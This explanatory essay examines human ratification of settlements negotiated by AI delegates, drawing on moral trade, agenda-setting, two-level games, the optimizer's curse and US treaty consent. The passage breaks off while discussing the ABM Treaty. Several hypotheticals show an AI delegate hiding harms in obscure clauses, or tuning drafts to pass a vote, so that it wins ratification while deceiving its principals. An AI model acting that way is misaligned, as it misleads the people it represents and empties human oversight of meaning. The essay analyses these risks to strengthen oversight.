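# Human ratification of AI-negotiated settlements

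## What it means to ratify a deal an AI has negotiated

Human ratification of AI-negotiated settlements is a proposed safeguard for bargaining between AI systems. The systems negotiate on behalf of people, but the text they agree on binds nobody until those people approve it. This copies older arrangements. Many treaties take effect only after a legislature consents to what diplomats have signed, and many unions' members vote on the contract their officials have negotiated with an employer.

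A *principal* is a person or group that someone negotiates for and that the deal would bind. A *delegate* is the negotiator, human or AI, who bargains for a principal. The *settlement* is the complete text that the delegates submit for approval. *Ratification* is the principals' approval of the settlement, without which it does not bind them, and a *ratifier* is anyone who can vote on it. The *fallback* is what happens if the ratifiers reject the settlement. The status quo may continue, talks may reopen, or the parties may fight. Ratifiers often face a *package vote*, a single yes or no on the whole text with no amendments.

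*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the standard definition of agency in American law, in which the principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Software gives no such consent, so control over an AI negotiator has to come from its instructions, from people who watch it work, or from people who can approve or reject the deal it negotiates. If nobody has to approve the deal, it is made as soon as the machines agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining by large language models (the systems behind chatbots), notes that once firms authorise such agents, the agents' offers and acceptances directly set the contract terms.

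### Moral trade and the two communities

Groups can bargain over what the future should contain, not just over money, as in supply contracts and refunds. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the main account of such bargains in *Moral Trade* (2015). A *moral trade* is an exchange in which parties with different values each judge the result better by their own values. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animal suffering, while her friend Paul cares about global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world has improved.

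Ord's formal definition requires that differences in the parties' moral views make the trade possible. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, the trade does not qualify, even if they disagree about ethics, because their different needs explain it. He calls a trade pure when both sides see a moral improvement. If Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would see a moral improvement while he would get cash.

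Victoria and Paul don't need ratification because they negotiate for themselves, their deal is two lines long, and either can leave at any time. Larger groups with rival values have more at stake. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that when such groups compete for power, each may expect to gain more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) extends the idea to cosmic resources. In one example, people with common-sense ideals shape the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants the greatest total wellbeing takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it values. According to the essay, superintelligent delegates should have the time to find such arrangements, and superintelligence should make iron-clad contracts possible. People ratifying such a deal would be approving terms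 that nobody could have worked out unaided, and they could not withdraw afterwards.

In a small hypothetical case, two communities hold competing claims to a large stock of future resources: land, water, energy and, later, sites beyond Earth. The Preservers want wilderness to stay untouched, while the Expanders want as many flourishing lives as possible. Because the Preservers care intensely about particular places and the Expanders care mostly about the number of lives, a careful division could satisfy both far better than splitting every valley evenly. Each community appoints an AI delegate, and the two delegates produce a settlement of 1,000 clauses.

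### One deal, from instructions to binding force

The deal starts with each side's instructions to its delegate. The Preservers tell theirs that old forests and undammed rivers come first, that deserts matter less, and that it must never give up the northern watershed. The Expanders set a minimum quality of life and ask for as many lives above it as the resources allow. The test of AI negotiators in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple example of exact instructions. In its 1,764 scenarios, mostly consumer disputes and private sales, the delegate receives two numbers, a threshold and a reservation value. It may accept an offer on its own if the offer reaches the threshold, must never accept one below the reservation value, and must ask first about anything in between.

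Then the delegates bargain, and their principals may supervise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* workshop notes describe Habermolt, an online debate system in which an AI agent argues for its user, who can read its arguments and correct it at any time. Liu's simulated principals also intervene, tightening the limit at the third turn in 30 percent of the situations. A Preserver who noticed her delegate offering up a wetland could do the same.

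When the delegates stop negotiating, they publish a draft, and each community holds a package vote on it. If both approve, the settlement takes effect and binds everyone in both communities, including those who voted no and members born later. If either refuses, the fallback in this example is a race in which each community claims whatever it can reach first.

The principal gives instructions before seeing any offers, so they fail on questions the principal did not foresee. They can also fail because the delegate ignores them. Across 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Liu found that 48 percent of the agreements reached breached at least one duty to the principal. Supervision can correct an offer while it is still easy to change, but the supervisor has to keep up with the talks, and two AI systems can exchange drafts faster than any committee can read them.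 Ratification comes last, so the ratifier sees the whole text and can ask how clause 12 interacts with clause 871, which no supervisor could have asked before both existed. But by then, a package vote only lets the ratifier accept or reject the whole deal.

When a delegate in Liu's test asks permission to accept an offer, the exchange resembles a simple form of ratification. The simulated principal approves any offer at or above the reservation value, so its review only compares two numbers, a comparison the Preservers cannot make.

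### Four gaps in what a ratifier knows

The *comprehension gap* is the difference between what a ratifier needs to know to judge a settlement and what the ratifier knows. It has four parts, and closing one may not narrow the others.

At 150 words a clause, the settlement is 150,000 words long and would take roughly ten hours of steady reading. Many ratifiers will read a summary instead, and even those who read the full text have to connect clauses that are far apart. For example, clause 12 protects all wilderness north of the river, but clause 640 defines wilderness as land without permanent structures, and clause 871 classes automated mines as temporary. A Preserver who knows only clause 12 believes that her community has won the whole north, when the settlement still allows automated mines there.

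A ratifier may also understand every word and still misjudge the consequences. Clause 305 lets the Expanders pump groundwater on their side of a boundary at a fixed yearly rate. The clause is clear, but whether the Preservers' wetlands on the other side dry out in eighty years depends on rainfall, geology and the growth of future towns. The delegates may have modelled all this, but a voter who receives the forecast cannot easily check it.

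The third unknown is what better deal was available. Ord pictures every possible arrangement as a point on a graph, with one party's moral assessment on each axis, and marks the default, the outcome if no trade takes place. A freely made trade has to beat the default for both sides. Many points can do that while some other point beats them in turn, and economists call the beaten points Pareto dominated. Suppose that each community could score outcomes from 0 to 100 by its own values:

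| Outcome | Preservers' score | Expanders' score |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback: a race for territory | 40 | 40 |
| The 1,000-clause settlement | 50 | 55 |
| A division the delegates never found | 75 | 80 |

Both communities are right to prefer the settlement to the race, and both vote yes, but each gives up 25 points it never knew about. Ord warns that parties can lose much of the possible gain this way, depending on how they negotiate.

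The fallback row can also mislead. Ord uses the term counterfactual trust for confidence that the other side would not have done its part anyway. The Expanders' promise to stay out of the high desert is worth little if they never meant to build there. They might even have drawn up plans for a desert city so that they would be paid to drop them. Ord imagines a similar case, in which a person starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

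Finally, a clause may have a hidden purpose. Clause 730, which provides that the most recent certified survey model settles boundary disputes, looks routine. But suppose that only the Expanders' delegate maintains such a model, and that it proposed the clause so that later surveys could move the boundary. Better hydrology would expose the groundwater problem in clause 305, which might be an honest mistake, but exposing the purpose of clause 730 takes evidence of who proposed it, what was traded for it, and what later use the proposer had in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* raises a related danger for treaties, that AI agents would exploit loopholes in the text whether or not a state had ordered them to. Similarly, the Preservers could not tell from the text whether the Expanders asked for clause 730 or their delegate wrote it unprompted.

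### Why values are harder to judge than prices

Someone who reviews a commercial bargain often has a yardstick. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures its agents against a theoretical equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. The comparison shows whether an agent created value, handed value to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none. Liu's measure is simpler. It is the share of the available gain that the delegate captured:

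(v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the agreement, r is the reservation value, and v* is the best value that a faithful delegate could have reached. A seller, for example, might take no less than $100 for a bicycle. If a faithful delegate could have sold it for $150 and the actual delegate sold it for $120, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. Liu can compute v* because the other side follows a fixed script. For the Preservers, r is the value of a race that has not happened, v is the value of a future under 1,000 clauses, and v* is the value of a deal that perhaps nobody has imagined.

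The long delay before results appear makes this worse. A firm that overpays for steel can find out from its accounts and bargain harder next year. Most of the ratifiers who approved clause 305 will be dead by the time its effects on the wetlands are visible, and they have no earlier settlement of the same kind to learn from.

The Expanders' whole interest depends on how the deal defines "flourishing", and a definition that seems adequate today may not stay adequate. Forethought points out that people with different theories of a good life agree for now on health, wealth and freedom, because those goods serve almost any goal. With more power over outcomes, the theories diverge, since a life engineered for the most pleasure may look nothing like a life that satisfies the most preferences. Even two people who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences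 are best, and what kinds of brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. A short definition in an annex could therefore decide most of what the Expanders gain.

Errors in such a settlement may also be permanent. Unlike Paul, who can go back to eating meat, the Preservers cannot get back a forest that took a thousand years to grow, and an iron-clad contract would stop them from reopening the clause that led to its loss. Forethought discusses this risk more generally as early lock-in, in which earlier decisions prevent later generations from reaching a very good future.

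Approval by both communities also gives outsiders no say. Ord says moral trade is guaranteed to improve things only by the values of those who trade, and may make things worse by the values of others. He thinks an overall loss is very unlikely if people of all views trade widely. This is less reassuring for a single large settlement between two communities, because outsiders may have no later trade in which to recover what they lost.

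### A check on the deal, or a source of legitimacy

People who regard the vote as a real check point first to the power to refuse. Delegates that need a majority have to write something a majority will accept, so the vote shapes the text before anyone casts a ballot. Either community can also reject a settlement that it thinks is worse than the fallback. Ratifiers don't each have to master every clause, because one hydrologist can read clause 305 and warn the rest, and a rival faction has every reason to look for a trick in clause 730. On some questions, the ratifiers are the best judges. No delegate, however capable, can overrule the Preservers on whether a managed park is what they meant by wilderness.

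Sceptics accept that delegates will draft with the vote in mind, but they draw the opposite lesson. A negotiator that predicts voters well can produce a text that passes but isn't good. For example, it can put the forests in the summary and leave the groundwater in clause 305. A yes vote then shows little more than that people preferred the package described to them over a fallback they feared. The vote does, however, give the text authority. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that AI agents can already draft legislation and even constitutions, and argues that their growing role in making law will unsettle theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. A ratification vote attaches a human decision to a text that no human wrote. The sceptics think it can do this without anyone having examined the text, which may be worse than no vote at all,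 because objectors will be told that the people have already agreed.

A sceptic can also grant that legitimacy has its own value. Two communities that have both voted for a division of the land may be less likely to fight over it, even if few voters understood the terms. But the Preservers wanted the vote to protect their wetlands as well as the peace. Whether it did depends on how they would have voted if a competent review had shown that clause 305 would drain the wetlands. A vote is a *rubber stamp* if its result would have been the same whatever a review of the deal found. This condition also has a formal test. A vote can be a rubber stamp even when turnout is high and every ratifier is sincere.

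## What a yes-or-no vote can protect

Ratifiers who understood everything could still approve a deal that most of them disliked. Suppose the comprehension gap is zero, so every voter has read all 1,000 clauses, can foresee their effects, and knows what will happen if the vote fails. The delegates still decide which text goes to the vote, which gives them considerable power.

### A proposal without a rival

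The economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this power in local spending referendums. A proposer, such as a school superintendent or a highway department, proposes a budget, and residents accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that it wants to spend as much as possible.

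If rival proposals could compete, standard theory predicts that the median voter's preferred amount would win. The median voter is the one in the middle when all voters line up by how much they want to spend. When an agenda setter faces no rivals, the median voter cannot hold out for her preferred amount. She compares the setter's figure with the fallback and votes for whichever she dislikes less.

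Suppose the settlement creates a joint agency to survey the boundary, and the vote concerns only its budget. The median voter's ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the vote fails, an older agency continues with a budget of 20. The drafters want the largest budget that will pass, so they propose 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. The median voter is indifferent between the two, and the proposal passes because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If a failed vote would leave no agency, the fallback is 0 and the drafters can get 100.

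If the voter's ideal budget is m and the fallback q is lower, the largest budget that passes is 2m − q. When m is 50, the drafters can pass at most 60 with a fallback of 40, and they cannot pass any increase with a fallback of 50 or more.

Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the voters refuse the new bridge, they keep the old one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a worthwhile new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, but the worse the old one is, the more money the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a sum that all of them would prefer to reduce, so even a unanimous yes does not show that anybody likes the terms.

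The model also implies that voters may do better with less power to refuse. If the survey agency could always spend 40 without asking, the drafters could get voters to approve only 60, compared with 100 when a no vote would mean no agency. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted the zero-base budgeting bills then before Congress, which were meant to cut waste by making agencies justify each federal programme's whole budget afresh every five years. If legislators could not bear to lose a programme, the threat of a zero budget might help its agency get more money.

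Some setters want less than the most that voters would accept. A setter whose ideal was 70 would stop there when the fallback was 20, though a fallback of 40 would still hold the proposal to 60. The basic model also assumes a single vote, full turnout, and a setter who knows what each voter will accept. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979), a follow-up, considers uncertain turnout and setters who can exploit a sequence of elections. The 1978 article proposed a statistical test but did not run it. The test would have used Oregon school districts, where a formula based on spending in 1916 set the amount a district could raise without a vote.

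AI delegates that predict votes well would closely resemble the setter in the spending model, who knows what each voter will accept. The model also assumes that the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it, which fits the delegates less well. If the vote fails, the Preservers and Expanders face a race for territory. Their delegates might make that race worse during the talks, for instance by advising each side to build up its survey fleet, and could then get worse terms approved.

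In the earlier scoring example, the race was worth 40 to the Preservers, so informed voters would reject a settlement worth 39 to them and accept one worth 41. Their veto protects them from deals worse than the race, but it cannot get them the better division that the delegates never found. It also protects only the majority, because a settlement can pass even if it leaves 49 percent of the Preservers worse off than the race would.

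### How the threat of rejection helps a delegate

The power to refuse can also strengthen a community's bargaining position during the talks. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other, and at Level II each side's constituents decide whether to ratify the result. Both sides must ratify the same agreement, so an amendment by one side counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it.

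Putnam calls the set of agreements that would pass at Level II a win-set. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, which is more likely when they are large. But a small win-set can help a negotiator, because he can say that he would gladly accept an offer but his people would not approve it.

Suppose the two communities are dividing 100 units of gain, and each would reject a share below 30. The Preservers' share can then fall anywhere from 30 to 70. If the Preservers adopt a supermajority rule, and the extra voters they now need insist on at least 50, the range shrinks to 50 to 70, which favours the Preservers. If those voters insist on 80, no deal is possible, since the Expanders will not accept 20.

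Putnam gives historical cases of both effects. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, and President Carter wrote that further American concessions would endanger its approval. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war was virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap.

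The idea that a constraint can strengthen a negotiator comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet, and still gains from selling at $16,000, has to accept that price or lose the sale.

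Schelling noticed the same tactic in wage talks. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may stir up their members to insist on $2, so that the employer believes the officials could not settle for less even if they wanted to. This works only if the other side can see the constraint. It can also go wrong if both sides commit themselves to incompatible positions.

Ratifiers who approve everything give their delegate no such help. If the Expanders' delegate knows that the Preservers will approve any text, the Preservers' share could fall anywhere in the range 0–70 instead of 30–70, and every added outcome is worse for them. Their own delegate can warn that they will never accept mines in the north, but the warning has no effect if the other delegate has predicted the vote correctly. A more skilled delegate may not solve this. Schelling points out that a sophisticated negotiator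 may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. Union members have sometimes won better terms by voting a contract down, which also shows employers that they are willing to do it again.

The other side may also try to weaken the constraint. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. The Expanders could similarly offer something to the Preserver districts whose votes decide the result, perhaps a local reservoir or a payment for each household. The Preservers' voters would then become easier to satisfy while their delegate was still negotiating.

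A community also has less leverage when its members want different things. Putnam describes a case with two possible deals, A and B. For the Preservers, A might save the forests and B the deserts:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | A | Fallback | B |
| 45 percent | B | Fallback | A |
| 10 percent | B | A | Fallback |

Either deal would beat the fallback 55 to 45, and B would beat A by the same margin if voters could choose between them. But a package vote offers them only one deal, so if the delegates submit A, it passes even though a majority prefers B. Putnam uses the case to show that a divided country may find it easier to reach an agreement abroad. Strict instructions to the negotiator could rule out deals that both countries would have ratified. The division also lets the delegates choose which deal the voters see.

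Packages can make deals possible that separate votes would prevent. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus, Japan agreed to try to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to lift controls on its domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that each of these policies had support at home from a powerful minority that could not have won alone. A majority might oppose higher oil prices, but some of its members would accept them in return for more jobs in export industries, which an international deal could offer and domestic bargaining could not. The Preservers might likewise accept limited mining in exchange for undammed rivers. But a package can also pass with a clause that nobody would have traded anything for, such as clause 730 on survey models, if most voters never notice it.

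In a footnote, Putnam cites Gilbert Winham's observation that complexity can strengthen a negotiator's position against the organisation he represents. Long texts have this effect because voters cannot reject terms over problems they have not noticed.

### When a warning should change the vote

Suppose that ratifiers cannot judge the settlement themselves. A reviewer, perhaps a panel of experts or a separate AI system, either passes the deal or issues a warning. Let g be the share of proposed deals that are good, meaning better than the fallback. Compared with the fallback, a good deal leaves the ratifiers better off by V, and a bad one leaves them worse off by L. The reviewer passes a good deal with probability t and a bad deal with probability f.

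If the ratifiers approve everything, their expected gain is gV − (1 − g)L. If they follow the reviewer, it is gtV − (1 − g)fL. The difference between the two gives the condition for heeding a warning. Rejecting after a warning pays only if

g(1 − t)V < (1 − g)(1 − f)L

The left side is the value of the good deals that the ratifiers lose to false alarms. The right side is the harm they avoid when the reviewer correctly warns about a bad deal.

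Suppose that 95 percent of deals are good, that a good deal gains 1 unit (V), and that a bad deal loses 5 (L). A weak reviewer passes 90 percent of the good deals and 80 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 deals, it warns about 95 of the 950 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Heeding its warnings gives up 95 units of gain to avoid 50 units of loss. The ratifiers should therefore approve every deal regardless of what the review finds, which means their vote blocks no bad deals.

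Suppose a better reviewer passes only 20 percent of the bad deals. It still raises 95 false alarms, but it catches 40 of the 50 bad deals. The comparison becomes 0.095 against 0.20, so the ratifiers should reject a deal when the reviewer warns them about it. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch more than 38 percent of the bad deals before its warnings should change a vote.

A larger possible loss can also make a warning worth heeding. If the ratifiers have only the weak reviewer but L rises to 50, the comparison is 0.095 against 0.50. After a warning, they should now vote no. But at this level of risk they should not trust the weak reviewer's approval either. Approving a deal that has passed review pays only if

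gtV > (1 − g)fL

The left side is 0.855 and the right side is 2.0, so the ratifiers do best by rejecting every deal. The review again makes no difference. It would affect the vote only if the reviewer let through no more than about 34 percent of the bad deals.

| Loss from a bad deal | Bad deals that pass review | False-alarm cost against harm avoided, after a warning | Gain against loss, after a pass | Best vote |
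|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 percent | 0.095 against 0.05 | 0.855 against 0.20 | Approve everything |
| 5 | 20 percent | 0.095 against 0.20 | 0.855 against 0.05 | Follow the review |
| 50 | 80 percent | 0.095 against 0.50 | 0.855 against 2.0 | Reject everything |
| 50 | 20 percent | 0.095 against 2.0 | 0.855 against 0.50 | Follow the review |

The calculation is simplest for recurring deals. A union that has voted on dozens of contracts can estimate how often its officials brought back a bad one. The Preservers have no such record, and losing the wetlands could hurt them far more than a good deal would help them. They have little basis for judging whether to count that loss as 5 or 50, although with a weak reviewer the best vote is always yes at 5 and always no at 50.

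The share of good deals may also depend on how people vote. If delegates learn that the ratifiers approve everything, they have less reason to avoid bad terms. With the weak reviewer and a loss of 5, the share of good deals could fall from 95 percent to about 91 percent before a warning became worth heeding. Until then, the ratifiers would still approve every deal, even as the share of bad ones nearly doubled.

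### Choosing the draft that looks best

So far, we have assumed that a deal is already good or bad before the vote, with a fixed chance of each. But delegates may write many drafts and submit the one they expect voters to like most. Even if every delegate is honest, the draft they choose will usually be worse than it looks.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. If someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option should on average prove worse than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to belong to an option that the person overrated. For example, if three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 0.85.

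Suppose that the delegates write 100 drafts. The drafts' true values to the Preservers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Voters see each value with an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and both the values and the errors follow the normal bell curve. On average, the best-looking draft then seems to be worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8. The true value is smaller because

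expected true value = apparent value × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half. If voters understand the text less well, so that the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the fraction falls to one tenth. The best-looking draft then seems to be worth about 7.9 but is really worth about 0.8. Someone who could see the true values would have chosen a draft worth about 2.5.

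If the fallback is worth 1 on this scale, the Preservers should approve the draft when the errors are small and reject it when they are large, even though the draft looks far more attractive when the errors are large. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which reduces each estimate according to how unreliable it is. With this correction, the Preservers would treat 7.9 as 0.8. They would not get a better draft, because cutting every estimate by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged.

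A longer search widens the gap between the winner's apparent value and its true value. With the larger errors, going from 100 drafts to 10,000 raises the apparent value by about 4.2 and the true value by only about 0.4. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of the simulated figures in their original article.

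In these examples, the search still helps the Preservers a little, because the errors are unrelated to how good a draft is. That is no longer true when a delegate conceals harm. Suppose the Expanders' delegate starts from the draft that looks worth 3.5 and is worth 1.8. The delegate allows more pumping under clause 305, where few voters will notice the harm, and uses part of the Expanders' gain to provide visible benefits to the Preservers. If each such change adds 1 to the apparent value and takes 1 from the true value, three changes produce a draft that looks worth 6.5 and is worth −1.2. Even a careful Preserver who halved the apparent value would expect a gain of about 3.2.

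The same result can occur without a deliberate lie if delegates search among drafts that gain visible benefits by accepting hidden harms. Worse drafts then tend to be overrated more. If we use the larger errors again and their correlation with true value is −0.5, the best-looking of 100 drafts would seem to be worth about 6.6 but would be worth about −0.5, which is worse than picking a draft at random. With errors this large, the winning draft has a negative expected value whenever the correlation is below about −0.33. Readers may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a delegate planned the concealment or kept whatever raised the predicted vote.

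### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). A board with the right to refuse a manager's plan may still approve whatever the manager proposes, because the manager knows much more about it.

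In their model, an agent looks for a project on a principal's behalf. With probability e, the agent learns what every project would yield, and the principal learns this for herself with probability E. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which is at most 1, measures how closely her interests match his. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

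EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose that B is 100, α is 0.6, and the agent has an 80 percent chance of being informed. A principal who learns nothing can expect 48 if she approves whatever the agent recommends. Refusing would leave her with nothing or force her to choose blindly among projects, some of which would bring her large losses, so she approves. If she has a 5 percent chance of being informed, she makes the decision in 5 percent of cases and the agent effectively makes it in 76 percent. In the other 19 percent, neither knows enough to act.

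In the model, the principal also scrutinizes a capable and trusted delegate less. Her benefit from becoming informed, rather than relying on the delegate, is (1 − αe)B. This is 52 with the figures above, but it falls to about 6 if α rises to 0.95 and e to 0.99. Each step of her research takes more effort than the last, so she does less of it when the benefit is smaller. Preservers with every reason to think their delegate competent and loyal would therefore read less of the settlement.

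Aghion and Tirole add that superiors lose real authority when they have too many matters to decide, when a decision is urgent, and when several principals share the benefit of intervening. A ratification vote can combine all these conditions. One Preserver might spend weeks on clause 305, but the whole community would share any benefit, and her ballot might not change the result. Voters lose more real authority if they wait for the final text. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who become involved only when a document reaches them usually have to approve it.

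A ratifier has less power than the principal in this model. Once informed, the principal can choose the project she likes best, but a Preserver who discovers a better division can only approve the settlement or face the race. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) studies a case closer to ratification, in which a boss knows only how past projects turned out and must approve or veto the new one.

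The case for blind approval depends on what the agent might propose. In the main version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than no project would. That assumption would be dangerous for a settlement that might drain the wetlands.

The right to refuse can also give an agent whose aims differ from the principal's a reason to keep her uninformed. Let β be the fraction of his best possible benefit that the agent can expect if the principal chooses the project, and let e be the probability that he knows which project he prefers. When she can overrule him, he gains from helping her become informed only if β is greater than e. A delegate that almost always knows which deal it prefers has an e close to 1, so it would volunteer information only if its interests matched the principal's almost perfectly. In this model, an agent who could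 not be overruled would always benefit from a better-informed principal.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a way for an uninformed principal to use that right. If one possible project would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that he is proposing a different one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can check instantly, without effort or expense. The delegates could point to the wording of clause 871 to prove that it classes automated mines as temporary, but they could not prove in the same way that the wetlands will survive eighty years of pumping.

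## Treaty consent: approval with conditions

The voters in the spending model could only accept or reject a proposal, but US senators can also approve a treaty with conditions. The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's "advice and consent" if two thirds of the senators present agree. George Washington went to the Senate chamber in August 1789 to get both, but according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties*, he became frustrated when the senators sent the treaty to a committee. Presidents now rarely ask for advice beforehand. They usually bring the Senate a finished text, as AI delegates would.

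### From signature to ratification

A treaty starts with negotiators who answer to the president. Their signature does not yet bind the country, although international law forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The president decides when to send the treaty to the Senate, and may never send it. The Secretary of State's accompanying letter usually analyses the text in detail, so senators get their first guide to the treaty from the administration that wants it approved.

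According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the treaty then goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can recommend approval or rejection, send the treaty on without a recommendation, or do nothing. The committee's hearings can be brief when nobody objects to a treaty, but it held 14 days of hearings on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The full Senate first considers the treaty's text, which a simple majority can amend. The Senate often skips this stage by unanimous consent. It then considers a resolution of ratification, the document that gives its consent. Senators can no longer amend the text at this point, but a simple majority can attach conditions to the resolution. The final vote needs two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend.

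Even then, the president still has to ratify the treaty and can decline to do so. A treaty between two countries takes effect when both have ratified it and exchanged the documents.

### Approving less than the whole text

A longer study by the same research staff, the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), explains the kinds of condition that senators use. The Preservers could use each of them on their own settlement:

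| Condition | What it does | Must the other side agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the text | Yes | Delete the rule in clause 871 that classes automated mines as temporary |
| Reservation | Changes one side's obligations without rewriting the text | Yes, in a two-party deal | The Preservers accept clause 305 but not pumping within ten miles of a wetland |
| Understanding | States how one side reads a term | Only if the other side thinks it changes the deal | "Certified" in clause 730 means certified by both communities |
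| Declaration | States a policy or position without changing any term | No | The Preservers intend to measure the wetlands every year |

The name of a condition does not determine its effect. If the Expanders think that "certified" never required both communities, they will see the Preservers' "understanding" as a counter-offer. In 1979, Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School, testified to senators about SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. He said that a reservation had the same effect as "a letter from my mother". The Foreign Relations Committee responded by sorting its proposed conditions into three groups: those the Soviet Union did not need to be told about, those it had to be told about, and those it had to accept explicitly. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan, but it used the same groups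 for a later treaty.

Conditions work best when the other side is willing to talk again. In October 1977, during congressional hearings on the Panama Canal treaties, President Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, issued a joint statement that clarified American rights. The Senate then wrote the statement into one of the treaties as two amendments. Reopening the text of a treaty among many countries is rarely practical. Some of these treaties also forbid reservations, so legislators must accept or reject the whole treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has repeatedly objected that such clauses prevent the Senate from doing its constitutional duty.

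The Preservers cannot use a reservation to exclude pumping near wetlands until somebody suspects a problem with clause 305. A condition can also make a treaty lose the votes it needs, because a simple majority can attach the condition but two thirds must approve the treaty with the condition attached.

### Treaties approved, rejected and left waiting

By 1999, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*, the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21. That is an approval rate of nearly 99 percent. Rejections have remained rare since then, though in 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities fell short of the required two thirds, with 61 votes for and 38 against.

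These totals omit treaties that never reached a final vote. The Genocide Convention was before the Senate from 1949 to 1986, although the committee recommended it five times. In 2000, the Senate returned SALT II to the president with 16 other treaties. A labour convention that President Truman submitted in 1949 was still pending when the Congressional Research Service published its 2001 study. Because presidents can hold back a treaty that would fail and the Senate can leave one in committee, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully senators review treaties.

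The best-known rejection, that of the Treaty of Versailles, shows how conditions can divide a majority. Most senators would have accepted some version of the treaty, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations, but no version got the required two thirds. Woodrow Wilson wanted quick approval, but senators debated the treaty for months, and many feared that the League would limit American sovereignty, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. In November 1919, the treaty failed both with and without the reservations drafted by Henry Cabot Lodge, the committee's chairman. In March 1920, a version with reservations won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of two thirds. Wilson had urged his supporters to reject it, so some senators who wanted the treaty voted with those who opposed it in any form.

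In October 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The floor text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Amendment to the CTBT* shows that Democrats had proposed to consent subject to six safeguards offered by President Clinton. But safeguards can reassure only senators whose objections they address, and many opponents doubted that anyone could detect every secret test, or that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing.

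### How the ABM Treaty acquired a second meaning

The closest precedent for a gap between what ratifiers understood and what negotiators wrote began with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that strong defences would push each side to build more missiles. One provision barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

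In March 1983, President Reagan announced that he wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included plans for weapons in space. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not prohibit developing and testing systems that used new technologies, although the government had said for thirteen years that it did.

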